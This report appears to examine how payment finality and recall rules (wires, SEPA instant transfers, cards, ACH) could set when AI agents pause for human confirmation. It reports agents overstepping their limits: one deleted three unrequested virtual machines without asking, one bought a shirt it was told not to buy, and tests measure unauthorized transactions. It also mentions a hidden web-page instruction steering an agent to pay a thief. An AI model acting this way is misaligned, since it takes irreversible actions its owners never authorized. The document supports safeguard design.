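# Settlement finality and recall windows as a basis for deciding when AI agents must pause

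## What a confirmation gate is, and what institutions mean by finality

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payment interface or a web browser. In each tool call, the agent supplies parameters, such as an amount and an account number, and the software behind the tool acts on them. Agents now pay bills, place trades and arrange shipments for people. A common safeguard is the confirmation gate, a rule that stops the agent before an action until a person approves it. Developers usually reserve the gate for actions that nobody can undo. Payment, securities and transport systems have long had rules that set when a sender can no longer withdraw an instruction and how long anyone can still ask for the money, securities or goods back.

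When an AI agent pays the wrong recipient, the time left to catch the mistake runs from nothing to several weeks, depending on how it paid. Suppose an agent uses the wrong account number to pay a supplier's 5,000-euro invoice, and its owner notices an hour later. If the agent scheduled an ordinary transfer for the next day, the bank may still be able to cancel it. If it sent an instant transfer, the money reached a stranger within seconds, and the bank can only ask for it back. If it paid the wrong merchant by card, the owner could dispute the charge for weeks, under certain conditions. The supplier might also be a software agent that bills in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two forms of such a payment. In the direct form, the tokens go straight to the recipient in a single settlement. In the escrow form, they go first to a contract,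 which releases them to the provider later.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment system, but research on agents often treats all payments alike. *CoAgent* (2026), a system that keeps several agents from overwriting one another's work, gives most tools a script that restores the earlier state, but it lists "executing a payment" among the few operations that are impossible to reverse at any cost. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, along with deleted account archives, and a completed settlement is indeed final in law. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. By that test, a card payment still open to dispute is not irreversible.

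### Why gates follow irreversibility

The simplest confirmation gate is a yes-or-no question put to a person before the agent acts. On the agent-building service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the agent pauses before running a particular function, and the service sends the function's name and parameter values to an application that can show them to the user for approval. For the invoice, the owner would see a payment function, a sum and an account number. A careful owner might spot the wrong digits, but the name and parameters alone would not show how long an owner who missed them had to correct the mistake.

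Getting a model to stop before a known category of action is close to solved in ordinary tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes training the agent to ask before finalizing actions that affect the state of the world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked before every financial transaction in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI reported confirmation rates of 98 to 100% for its GPT-5.6 models. Deciding which actions belong in the category is harder.

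Requiring confirmation for every action doesn't work well because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved. The article also describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The absolute numbers should be treated with caution, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Low stakes do not easily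 explain the decline, though, because the stakes did not change as the session went on.

Users also reject 39% of the same agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently can say no when a question seems worth their attention.

The approval burden, the number of times a gate interrupts a person during legitimate work, also matters outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through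 familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. One of the study's proposals is to show in the prompt how recoverable an action is and keep stronger warnings for consequences that are hard to recover from.

An agent that never asks for confirmation creates a different problem, because it may take actions the user did not authorize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on office tasks designed to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar resources. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unauthorized-transaction rate of 38.0% without a confirmation policy and 7.4% with one. The policy made less difference for the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Some errors cannot be undone. OpenAI describes an internal case in which a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without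 asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone.

The usual compromise is to ask for approval only when nobody can undo the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also considers impact, which makes sense because an irrevocable payment of two euros hardly needs a pause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which routine reversible actions proceed on their own and irreversible or costly ones wait for explicit approval. Medium-risk actions go ahead with a notification, and the user has a short interval, such as 30 seconds, to cancel before they become final. Lecture slides from UT Austin place the approval mechanism "at the boundary where effects become shared or irreversible".

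A developer can define that boundary beforehand, or a model can estimate it. In a baseline in *POLAR* (2026), a language model receives a tool's name and arguments and outputs one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". For the invoice, the model's input would include the amount and the account number, but not the payment system, unless the tool's name indicated it.

### Principle 8

Payment systems define finality in writing. The standard international definition comes from the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, 24 standards for payment systems, securities depositories, clearing houses and similar institutions. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (CPSS), a committee of central banks, and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published them with their *Cover note to final report and two consultative documents* (2012).

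Under Principle 8, on settlement finality, a system's rules should clearly define when settlement is final. Settlement should be final by the end of the value date (the day the payment is due), and preferably during the day or in real time. The rules should also define the point after which a participant may not revoke an unsettled instruction.

CPSS and IOSCO define final settlement as the "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer of money, securities or another asset, or the discharge of a debt by the system or its members under the terms of the underlying contract. Irrevocable means that the sender cannot take the transfer back. Unconditional means that the transfer no longer depends on anything else, such as another bank paying its share. In a footnote, they call final settlement "a legally defined moment". The system's rules and the underlying law, including insolvency law, determine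 that moment, so a balance on a screen does not prove finality. CPSS and IOSCO think that establishing the moment generally requires a well-reasoned legal opinion, particularly across borders. An agent cannot be expected to work this out from a payment interface that returns "success".

An instruction becomes irrevocable once its sender can no longer withdraw it unilaterally, which can happen before settlement is final. The interval between irrevocability and finality can be almost zero in a real-time gross settlement system, which settles each payment individually as it arrives. It is longer in a system that nets payments against one another and settles the balances in batches. CPSS and IOSCO want the interval to be short because participants are exposed to the risk of one another's default until settlement is complete.

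A "participant" is a member of the system, typically a bank. The agent's owner is only a customer of that bank, and the customer's right to withdraw an order depends on the bank's terms and on payments law. That right may end well before the bank's own right does.

### What finality law is for

Suppose Bank A pays Bank B 50 million euros at ten in the morning, B uses the money to pay Bank C at eleven, and A collapses at three. If A's administrator could cancel the morning's payment, B would suddenly be 50 million short, and C would have reason to worry about B. Insolvency law in some places has allowed this through a "zero-hour" rule, which dates an insolvency from the first moment of the day and so opens to challenge everything the failed firm has paid out since midnight. The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that finality protection overrides this rule, so nobody can unwind transactions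 that settled on the day of the insolvency just because the firm has gone into administration.

The European Union legislated to the same end in 1998 with its Settlement Finality Directive. According to the European Parliament's *Banks* (1998), a summary of the act, transfer orders are irrevocable once they have entered a system, and insolvency proceedings have no retroactive force. A European Commission report on EUmonitor, a site that follows EU legislation, is more exact about the timing: the cut-off for revocation is a moment that the system's own rules define, and the Directive protects it by disapplying certain national insolvency rules. (Member states have transposed the Directive differently, according to the European Parliament's *Banks and financial markets*.)

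The ban on late revocation similarly protects banks that count on incoming money to fund their own payments. They would run short if senders could cancel in the afternoon. A clear finality point also helps when a member is already failing. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), a national version of these rules for clearing houses, says such a point lets everyone affected establish their positions quickly.

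Finality protects those who received money and passed it on, not a sender who used the wrong account number. It can do so only if a mistaken transfer settles as firmly as a correct one. Banks and courts have strong reasons to keep the finality point clearly defined, so a gate's designer can depend on it as a sign of when the sender has lost control. It is a much weaker sign of whether the sender will lose the money, because although no one can unwind the original transfer, the recipient can still return the money in a new one.

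### Five moments between sending and loss

A recall is a request, made after execution, for the receiving side to return the money, securities or goods. The recall window is the period in which the rules allow a recall, return, chargeback or cancellation. When one of these succeeds after settlement, the result is usually compensation, a second action that makes up for the effect of the first at some cost, without exactly restoring the earlier state.

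*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict standard for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the responsible person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A recalled payment fails the last two conditions, because someone else has to cooperate and an outsider has already received the money. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that having a refund operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded. Even if the stranger returns the 5,000 euros, the supplier has still had to wait and may have charged a late fee.

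Practical irreversibility is the point after which nobody can avoid the loss, whether or not the rules still allow a reversal. If the recipient has emptied the account and disappeared, a recall cannot recover the money, even if the recall window is still open.

| Moment | What changes | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction sent | The tool call reaches the payment provider | The owner may still be able to withdraw the order |
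| Irrevocable | The sender can no longer withdraw it unilaterally | Stopping the payment takes someone else's help |
| Settled | The transfer is irrevocable and unconditional | The payment stands even if a bank in the chain fails |
| Recall window closes | The rules no longer provide for a request to reverse it | The owner must rely on goodwill or a court |
| Practical irreversibility | Nobody can in fact avoid the loss | The stranger has spent the money and cannot repay it |

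Real systems often depart from this order. With an instant transfer, the first three moments can occur within seconds of one another. Some fast payment systems credit the recipient at once and let the banks settle later, so the recipient can spend the money and make the loss practically irreversible before settlement. A card payment can settle weeks before the payer's right to dispute it expires. In an escrow payment, the transfer from the payer is final on the blockchain even though the provider does not have the tokens. Practical irreversibility has no fixed place in the order because it depends on what the recipient does, and no rulebook sets a time for that.

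A gate can act only at the start of this line, before the tool call goes out. The later moments matter because they tell us in advance how much room for repair there will be afterwards. The question is whether these published moments can place an agent's pauses better than a model's own judgement of what is irreversible. They have two advantages: people fixed them beforehand, for reasons unconnected with any agent, and they separate payments that look identical in a tool call. But the people who fixed them were worried about failing banks, not wrong account numbers. How much that matters depends partly on what the model knows. Its judgement is easy to improve on if it has only a function name and an account number, but may be harder to improve on if it has read the payment system's rulebook.

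## Wires and instant transfers: final within seconds, recalled only by request

Bank transfers settle quickly, and the sender's right to withdraw one usually ends before anybody notices a mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agent, paying a 5,000-dollar invoice, wires the money to the wrong account through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's real-time gross settlement system. Two sets of rules determine when it is too late to stop the payment. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, covers wire transfers. Regulation J, a Federal Reserve rule, applies Article 4A to Fedwire and adds to it.

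### One wire, step by step

Under Article 4A, a wire is a chain of separate instructions called payment orders. The agent sends a payment order to the company's bank, Bank A. Bank A sends a second order to the Federal Reserve, which sends a third to the stranger's bank, Bank B. A sender's power to cancel depends on whether the receiving bank has accepted the order.

Under section 4A-209, Bank A accepts the company's order by executing it, which means sending its own order onward. The Fed then debits Bank A's account and credits Bank B's. Under Regulation J, the Fed's payment to Bank B occurs, and is final, when the Fed credits Bank B's account or sends the payment order, whichever comes first.

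Bank B usually accepts the order at the same instant, without anybody there making a decision. The recipient's bank accepts an order at the earliest of several events, one of which is receiving full payment, and on Fedwire the payment arrives with the order. Receiving payment does not count as acceptance if the recipient has no account at the bank, so a wire to a number that belongs to nobody normally comes back. A wire to somebody else's number normally does not, because Section 4A-207 lets Bank B rely on the number even if the order names a different person, as long as the bank does not know about the mismatch.

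Bank B still has to pay the stranger. Under section 4A-405, a credit to the stranger's account becomes payment when Bank B tells the stranger that the money is available to withdraw, lawfully applies it to a debt, or makes it available in some other way. If the stranger has an overdraft, Bank B could therefore apply the money to it before the stranger has seen it. Bank B generally cannot enforce a right to take the money back if it is not paid itself. The section makes exceptions for certain systems, such as those whose rules make payments provisional.

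The company loses control when Bank A executes the order, and settlement follows almost at once. The company cannot see when execution happens, so it cannot time a confirmation gate to that moment. Bank A might execute within a second, or it might hold an order that missed the day's cut-off until the next morning, and the payment interface may return "submitted" in both cases. A cautious designer therefore cannot rely on being able to cancel after the tool call.

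### Cancelling after acceptance

Under section 4A-211, a cancellation takes effect if it reaches the bank early enough for the bank to have a reasonable opportunity to act on it before accepting the payment order. After acceptance, a cancellation takes effect only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it without the bank's agreement.

Bank A's agreement alone does not help the company, because Bank A has already sent its own order on. Bank A must cancel that order too, and each later bank must cancel its own, down the chain to Bank B. Once Bank B has accepted, a cancellation can take effect only if nobody authorised the original order, or if a sender's mistake produced a duplicate, an excessive amount or a payment to someone not entitled to it. The wire to the stranger falls into the last category. A company that merely regrets a purchase has no grounds for cancellation,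 even if the banks agree to it.

Bank B has little reason to agree to a cancellation, even when the sender has a valid ground. Cancelling nullifies its acceptance, so it has to give up the 5,000 dollars and can recover the money from the stranger only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. The stranger may already have spent it. Section 4A-211 moves this risk back to the sender, who must by default cover the losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees, of a bank that agrees to cancel after acceptance, even if the cancellation fails. Reversing a small wire can therefore cost more than the wire was worth, which a yes-or-no label for reversibility would not show.

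The two American instant-payment systems give the sender even less time. The Federal Reserve launched FedNow in 2023, and The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, has run RTP since 2017. Both operate around the clock and normally put money in the recipient's account within seconds. The part of Regulation J that covers FedNow requires the recipient's bank to make the funds available immediately after accepting the order. That bank may take extra time before accepting if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is not entitled or permitted to receive the money, but the sender has no equivalent pause.

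In both systems, the sender's bank can send a return request, a standard message that asks for the money back and gives a reason. The request does not move any money, and the recipient's bank can either send a new payment back or refuse. Giving an agent a tool for sending return requests therefore does not make its payments reversible, though a model that judges reversibility from a list of tools could easily conclude that it does.

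### A SEPA instant transfer

An instant transfer in euros, such as one paying the European owner's 5,000-euro invoice, follows the rulebook of the European Payments Council, a banking-industry body that manages the payment schemes of the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA). The time limit runs from when the bank receives the order, which under the 2025 rules is the moment the payer authorises it, according to slides from the Council. The banks and the clearing system between them then have nine seconds to make the money available to the payee, according to the Council's scheme overview, *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. The legal maximum is ten seconds. If exceptional circumstances make the banks miss it, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account.

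The scheme no longer caps the amount, though a bank may still set its own limit. Without one, an agent could send 5 million euros as quickly as 5,000.

Under the European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024), banks should reject an instant transfer if the account number (IBAN) has an invalid format or does not exist at the payee's bank. The IBAN's two check digits also catch most typing errors. The dangerous error is a valid IBAN that belongs to the wrong person, perhaps because the agent picked the wrong supplier from a list.

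Once the stranger has the money, the owner must use one of two procedures to ask for it back. In the stronger one, the only one the rulebook calls a "recall", the payer's bank asks to cancel the transfer, on its own initiative or at the payer's request. In the weaker one, a "request for recall by the originator", the payer asks for the money back and the bank passes on the request. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024), in effect since 5 October 2025, sets out both procedures for ordinary transfers. The Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) gives the same reasons and deadlines for instant transfers. These terms are still current, because a later version of the rulebooks changed only a date for address formats and no other business rules.

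| What went wrong | Procedure | Time limit | Who can agree to return the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment went out twice | Recall | 10 banking business days after execution | The payee, or the payee's bank if law or contract allows |
| A technical problem produced an erroneous transfer | Recall | 10 banking business days after execution | The payee, or the payee's bank if law or contract allows |
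| Fraud | Recall | 13 months after execution | The payee, or the payee's bank if law or contract allows |
| Wrong account number | Payer's request | 13 months after the debit | The payee |
| Wrong amount | Payer's request | 13 months after the debit | The payee |
| The payer gives no specific reason | Payer's request | 13 months after the debit | The payee |

The owner's mistake falls under the weaker procedure, a request. The payer's bank must warn the owner that a request does not guarantee repayment, which depends on the payee's consent. In a true recall, national law and the bank's contract with the payee may allow the payee's bank to debit the account immediately, but the bank may also choose, or be required, to ask the payee first.

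The length of the recall window is therefore a poor measure of how easily the money can be recovered. A duplicate payment has a two-week window but a fairly strong recall procedure. A payment to the wrong account has a 13-month window, but the recipient can refuse to return the money. A gate that ranked these errors by days remaining would wrongly treat the second as easier to recover from. The 13-month limit is also not strict, since the rulebook allows the payer's bank to reject an older request but does not require it to.

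An agent's error does not always clearly belong to one procedure. An agent that pays the same invoice twice has produced a duplicate. If an agent adds a zero to the amount, only a payer's request is available, even though the error might seem to be a technical problem, because the European Payments Council lists "technical or human error" by the payer as a possible cause of a wrong amount. A payment to a thief is harder to classify when an instruction hidden in a web page tricked the agent into making it. It looks like fraud, but the Council's guidance on fraud describes a fraudulently executed transfer, and here the owner's agent gave the order.

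### What happens to the request

Suppose the agent paid on Monday 2 November 2026 and the stranger's bank received the owner's request the same day. That bank has 15 banking business days to reply. The European Payments Council clarifies that counting starts on the next banking business day, so the reply is due by Monday 23 November if no bank holiday intervenes. If the stranger does not respond, the bank must send a refusal.

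The rulebook allows only one recall per transfer and, for ordinary transfers, one payer's request. The ECB's *Alignment of TIPS to the 2025 Version of the EPC SCT Inst* (2024), a change request for the central bank's instant settlement system, confirms the one-recall limit for instant transfers. It also notes that the system will not enforce the limit because the ECB expects banks to do so. Agents often retry failed calls, but an agent that files a recall with a weak explanation may use up the owner's only chance before the owner knows anything went wrong.

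The owner may not learn why a recall was refused. The payee's bank has separate codes for a refusal by the payee, a closed account and an account with too little money. In some SEPA countries, however, data-protection rules forbid the bank from reporting insufficient funds, and the European Payments Council tells it to use the code for a customer's refusal instead. The owner then cannot tell whether the payee still has the money or has spent it, although a lawsuit makes much more sense if the payee still has it. In either case, the suggested next step is to contact the payee directly, outside the scheme.

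Even a successful recall may not restore the full amount. The payee's bank may charge a fee for a positive answer, which may include any loss from converting the money into another currency and back. The process is also slow for the banks. CFONB's *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banking standards body, describes a recall as a request for a refund that involves numerous manual interventions. CFONB offers a separate reversal service for certain clear processing problems on the sending side, but a mistake by the customer's agent would be unlikely to qualify.

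Ordinary SEPA transfers use the same procedures but settle more slowly, so the payer's bank may have time to send a recall before the banks have settled. If it does, the clearing system can cancel the transfer under its own procedures. The payer's bank can get the money to the payee's bank at any time up to the end of the next banking business day, so this window may last for hours or not exist at all.

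### Pauses that already exist

Article 80 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive normally prevents a payer from revoking an order once the bank has received it. If the payer and the bank have agreed on a later execution date, however, the payer may revoke the order until the end of the business day before that date. If an agent schedules a payment on Monday for an invoice due on Friday, the owner can cancel it until the end of business on Thursday without anyone else's consent. The owner loses this right if the agent pays instantly on Monday, and the supplier gains little because it was not expecting the money until Friday.

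Since October 2025, the European Union has also required banks in the euro area to offer verification of payee, which compares the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises the transfer. The service is free to the payer and covers both ordinary and instant transfers (Payment Expert, 2026). In the invoice example, it should report that the stranger's account does not match the supplier's name. That is more useful than knowing when the payment will become final, because it is evidence that this particular payment is wrong.

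However, verification only warns the payer, who may still send the payment. If the agent receives the warning and dismisses it, the owner is no better protected than before, so the result has to reach the gate. Business customers can opt out when they submit payments in batches, as a company's agent might well do. The check also fails against a forged invoice that gives a thief's real name and account number.

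If the payer goes ahead with a wrong IBAN, the law mostly protects the bank that followed it. Article 88 of the Directive treats a payment as correctly executed with respect to the payee if it went to the account number the payer supplied. The payer's bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If it fails, it must give the payer, on written request, the information it has that the payer needs for a legal claim.

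In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a payer's bank delay a domestic sterling payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, when the money would normally have to reach the payee's bank. It can then delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but only to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay unless that would be unlawful. This is close to a confirmation gate, except that the bank asks for the confirmation and does so only for suspicious payments. It would not catch an agent that pays the wrong person by mistake when no one is committing fraud.

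Brazil's main pause on instant payments comes after settlement. In 2021 its central bank added the Special Return Mechanism (MED, from its Portuguese initials) to Pix, the instant-payment system it runs. A victim of fraud has 80 days to contest a payment. The recipient's bank then blocks whatever money is still in the account while the banks investigate, for up to seven days, and returns it if they confirm the fraud. The mechanism also covers operational failures by the banks, but not cases where a user typed in the wrong recipient.

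Under the original mechanism, the bank could block only the first account that received the money, and thieves moved the money to another account within minutes. So the central bank changed the rules in 2025 to let banks trace the money through later accounts and block it there, and it made the tracing compulsory from February 2026. It also required banks to let customers contest a payment in the app, without speaking to an employee.

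### How much money comes back

Figures on recovery are scarce, and those available concern fraud. According to Brazilian press reports based on central-bank data, victims got back less than a tenth of the Pix money they contested under the original mechanism. In the United States, the recovery team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center contacts banks to freeze money from reported frauds. In 2024 it acted on a selected group of about 3,000 incidents involving some 848 million dollars, and banks froze about 66% of the money.

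The two figures are not directly comparable. A freeze is not yet a repayment, and the FBI team takes on cases in which it still has some chance of catching the money. The Brazilian figure covers a mass-market system in which many victims complain late. Neither figure is much evidence about honest mistakes, where the recipient is not trying to hide and may return the money when asked. At most, the figures show that complaining quickly matters a great deal, which favours an agent that notifies its owner of every large payment immediately, even when it does not ask for approval first.

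A bank may also reimburse a victim without recovering the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses tricked into sending domestic transfers, up to 85,000 pounds per claim, whether or not the thief is caught. The scheme does not cover payments sent to the wrong account by mistake, so it would not help the owner of the mistaken agent.

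### Citibank and Revlon

A wire can settle even if the recipient isn't entitled to the money, as the best-known mistaken wire of recent years shows. Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send them about 7.8 million dollars in interest but sent nearly 900 million, mostly its own money, paying off the whole loan three years early.

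One contractor in India entered the payment into Citibank's loan software, a second contractor checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The software could handle the interest payment only by treating the loan as if Revlon were repaying it in full, with the principal diverted to an internal account. To divert the principal, the staff had to fill in three fields, but all three people believed that one was enough.

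Before the money left, the software displayed a warning that funds would go out of the bank and prompted the staff to confirm, but it did not show the amount. The interest was supposed to go out of the bank, so the warning was also true of the payment they intended. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, Citibank's staff were handling real money under a procedure designed to catch errors. But the second and third approvals added little because everyone shared the same misunderstanding.

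Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders complied, but others kept about $500 million. They had a respectable argument, because Revlon owed them the money and the payments matched the debt to the cent. New York's "discharge for value" rule allows a creditor to keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. Like settlement finality, the rule protects people who rely on money they have received.

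In February 2021, a federal district court in New York ruled for the lenders. It found that they had not known about the mistake and that a reasonable lender would not have suspected a bank like Citibank of making one so large. In September 2022, the federal appeals court vacated that judgment. It held that the lenders should have asked questions because Revlon was in financial trouble, the loan was not due until 2023, and nobody had given the usual notice of early repayment. The court also held that the rule protects a creditor only if the debt is already due.

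The wires were final under both rulings, but the courts disagreed about who was entitled to the money. That depended on the lenders' knowledge and the terms of a loan agreement, and an agent could not have learned either from Fedwire's rules. The stranger who received the 5,000-dollar invoice payment has less legal protection than the lenders, because the company owed the stranger no debt that the payment could discharge. The company would probably have a good claim for restitution, but it would have to find the stranger, and suing over 5,000 dollars may not be worth the cost.

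## Cards, direct debits and ACH payments: reversible for weeks, under conditions

Card payments, direct debits and some payments through ACH, the American network that processes ordinary bank transfers in batches, can be reversed over the recipient's objection, because the rules let the payer's bank take the money from the payee's bank. A mistaken wire or instant transfer usually comes back only if the recipient agrees. The time limits for these reversals range from two banking days to more than a year, but they exist mainly for theft and for merchants that fail to deliver. Most don't apply when an agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop, so they are a weak reason for a gate's designer to let an agent pay by card without asking while making it ask before a wire.

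### From authorisation to chargeback

When an agent pays 30 dollars for a shirt by card, the retailer's bank (the acquirer) sends a request through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The issuer authorises the payment by approving the request and reserving 30 dollars of the cardholder's credit or balance, but no money moves yet. The retailer then captures the payment by telling its bank to collect the money, often when it ships the shirt. Before capture, the retailer can cancel the authorisation, and the issuer releases the 30 dollars.

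In clearing, the acquirer sends the final transaction record through the network to the issuer, and the network works out the net amount each bank owes. In settlement, usually a day or two later, the banks pay those amounts and the acquirer pays the retailer.

A chargeback leaves that settlement in place and sends a new payment in the opposite direction. The issuer files a dispute for one of the reasons in the network's rules, and the network moves the 30 dollars from the acquirer back to the issuer. The acquirer then recovers the money from the retailer under their contract. If the retailer has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the acquirer generally takes the loss. A chargeback can therefore succeed even after the recipient has spent the money, when the recall of an instant transfer would fail.

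The retailer can contest a chargeback by sending evidence through its bank, and if the two banks disagree, the card network decides. Since 2023, Visa's rules have let an online retailer defeat a fraud claim by showing two undisputed purchases made on the same card 120 to 365 days earlier that match the disputed one on details such as the device or delivery address. An agent that shops at the same store for months may give the store this evidence.

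### Who can dispute a card payment, and for how long

Under Visa's 2025 rules, an issuer had 120 days from the processing date to dispute a fraudulent payment and 75 days to dispute one that the merchant had put through without proper authorisation. For goods or services that never arrived, the 120 days ran from the expected delivery date, up to a maximum of 540 days after processing. If an agent booked a flight eleven months ahead and the airline failed to provide it, the issuer might still be able to dispute the payment after the departure date. Mastercard allowed 120 days for fraud and most complaints about goods, and 90 days for authorisation errors. The networks revise these rules often (Visa twice a year), so a developer who writes "120 days" into a gate has to keep checking the number.

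The network rules give these rights to the issuer, and the cardholder can only ask the issuer to use them. American consumers also have their own rights by law. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit-card holder can report a billing error in writing within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement that shows it. Billing errors include unauthorised charges, wrong amounts and goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, and the consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. For defective goods, a separate provision lets the consumer refuse to pay the issuer what is still owed on the purchase. The consumer must first have tried to settle with the merchant, and the provision generally applies only if the purchase cost more than 50 dollars and took place in the consumer's home state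 or within 100 miles of home.

Debit cards, which an agent may be able to tell from credit cards only by the number, fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E. The consumer again has 60 days from the statement to report an error, but the list of errors is shorter. It covers unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and bookkeeping mistakes, but not a shirt that arrives torn or never arrives. For those problems, a debit-card holder has to rely on the network's rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at The Clearing House's annual conference raised this difference in connection with agents' purchases.

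### ACH payments and direct debits

ACH carries credits, in which the payer sends money, and debits, in which a business pulls money from the payer's account with the payer's permission. Nacha, the association that maintains the network's rules, sets the time limits. In a SEPA direct debit, the euro-area equivalent of an ACH debit, the payer signs a standing permission that lets the payee collect the money. The table gives the ACH limits as of 2025 and the SEPA limits for the core scheme, which consumers use.

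| Payment | What the rules provide | Who can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH credit or debit | Reversal of a duplicate, a wrong amount, a wrong recipient or certain wrong dates | The sender, through its bank | Five banking days after settlement, and 24 hours after discovering the error |
| ACH credit or debit | Ordinary return, for example because the account is closed or lacks funds | The receiving bank | Start of the second banking day after settlement |
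| ACH debit from a business account | Return of an unauthorised debit | The business, through its bank | Start of the second banking day after settlement |
| ACH debit from a consumer account | Return of an unauthorised debit | The consumer, through the bank | About 60 days after settlement |
| SEPA direct debit | Refund without any reason | The payer | Eight weeks after the debit |
| SEPA direct debit | Refund of an unauthorised debit | The payer | 13 months after the debit |

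If the American company's agent had sent the 5,000 dollars by ACH credit instead of by wire, the company could have sent a reversal, which is a debit against the stranger's account. Sending money to the wrong recipient is one of the listed reasons for a reversal, but regretting a purchase is not. The stranger's bank can still return the reversal unpaid if the account is empty or closed. The 24-hour limit raises a problem for automated bookkeeping. If the agent notices the error on Friday and reports it on Monday, the stranger's bank could argue that the company discovered it on Friday and missed the deadline.

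After the five days, the company's bank can still ask the stranger's bank to return the money. Since April 2025, the stranger's bank has had to answer within ten banking days, but it may refuse.

The gap between consumer and business deadlines is much wider than any in the card rules. A consumer has about 60 days to dispute a debit by signing a statement that it was unauthorised. A business usually has to tell its bank by the day after the debit. An agent that reviews a small firm's books every Friday would miss most of the business deadlines, though a weekly review would be adequate for the owner's personal account.

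The eight-week SEPA refund comes closer to undoing a payment than anything else in these systems. The payer needs no reason, the payee cannot contest the refund through the scheme, and the payer's bank collects the money from the payee's bank. The refund does not cancel the debt, though. If an agent signs the owner up for a year of software, the owner can take back each monthly debit for eight weeks, but the supplier can still sue for the subscription. Companies that use the separate business-to-business scheme give up the refund for debits they authorised.

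A direct debit also moves the agent's decision ahead of the payment. The agent gives the supplier permission to collect, and the supplier then starts each payment itself. A gate that checks only payment calls would therefore miss the call that grants this permission.

### The same shirt, bought three ways

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes an owner who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The dispute rules treat this purchase, a thief's purchase and an ordinary mistake quite differently.

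If a thief orders the shirt with stolen card details, every system described here protects the owner. Federal law caps the owner's liability on a credit card at 50 dollars. The cap on a debit card is also 50 dollars if the owner reports the loss or theft within two business days of learning about it, and 500 dollars after that. There is no cap on debit card transfers made more than 60 days after the statement if an earlier report would have prevented them.

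Suppose the owner asked the agent to buy a medium shirt and it ordered a large. The owner authorised the agent to buy, and the retailer delivered what the agent ordered, so there are no good grounds for a chargeback or an unauthorised return. The owner's best hope is the shop's returns policy. In the EU, consumers who buy online can also withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, which covers an agent's mistake as well as their own. The right does not extend to hotel rooms for fixed dates, passenger transport or made-to-order goods, and US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

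The shirt that the owner told the agent not to buy is the hardest of the three cases. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without authority and that does not benefit the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or password to, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer fully liable.

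This definition doesn't fit AI agents well, but under most of the likely readings the owner has a weak argument that the transfer was unauthorized. If the agent is just the owner's tool, no other person started the transfer. If the company that runs the agent counts as the other person, the owner gave that company access. The owner has a better argument if the agent had only search access and got the card some other way, or if an attacker hijacked the agent.

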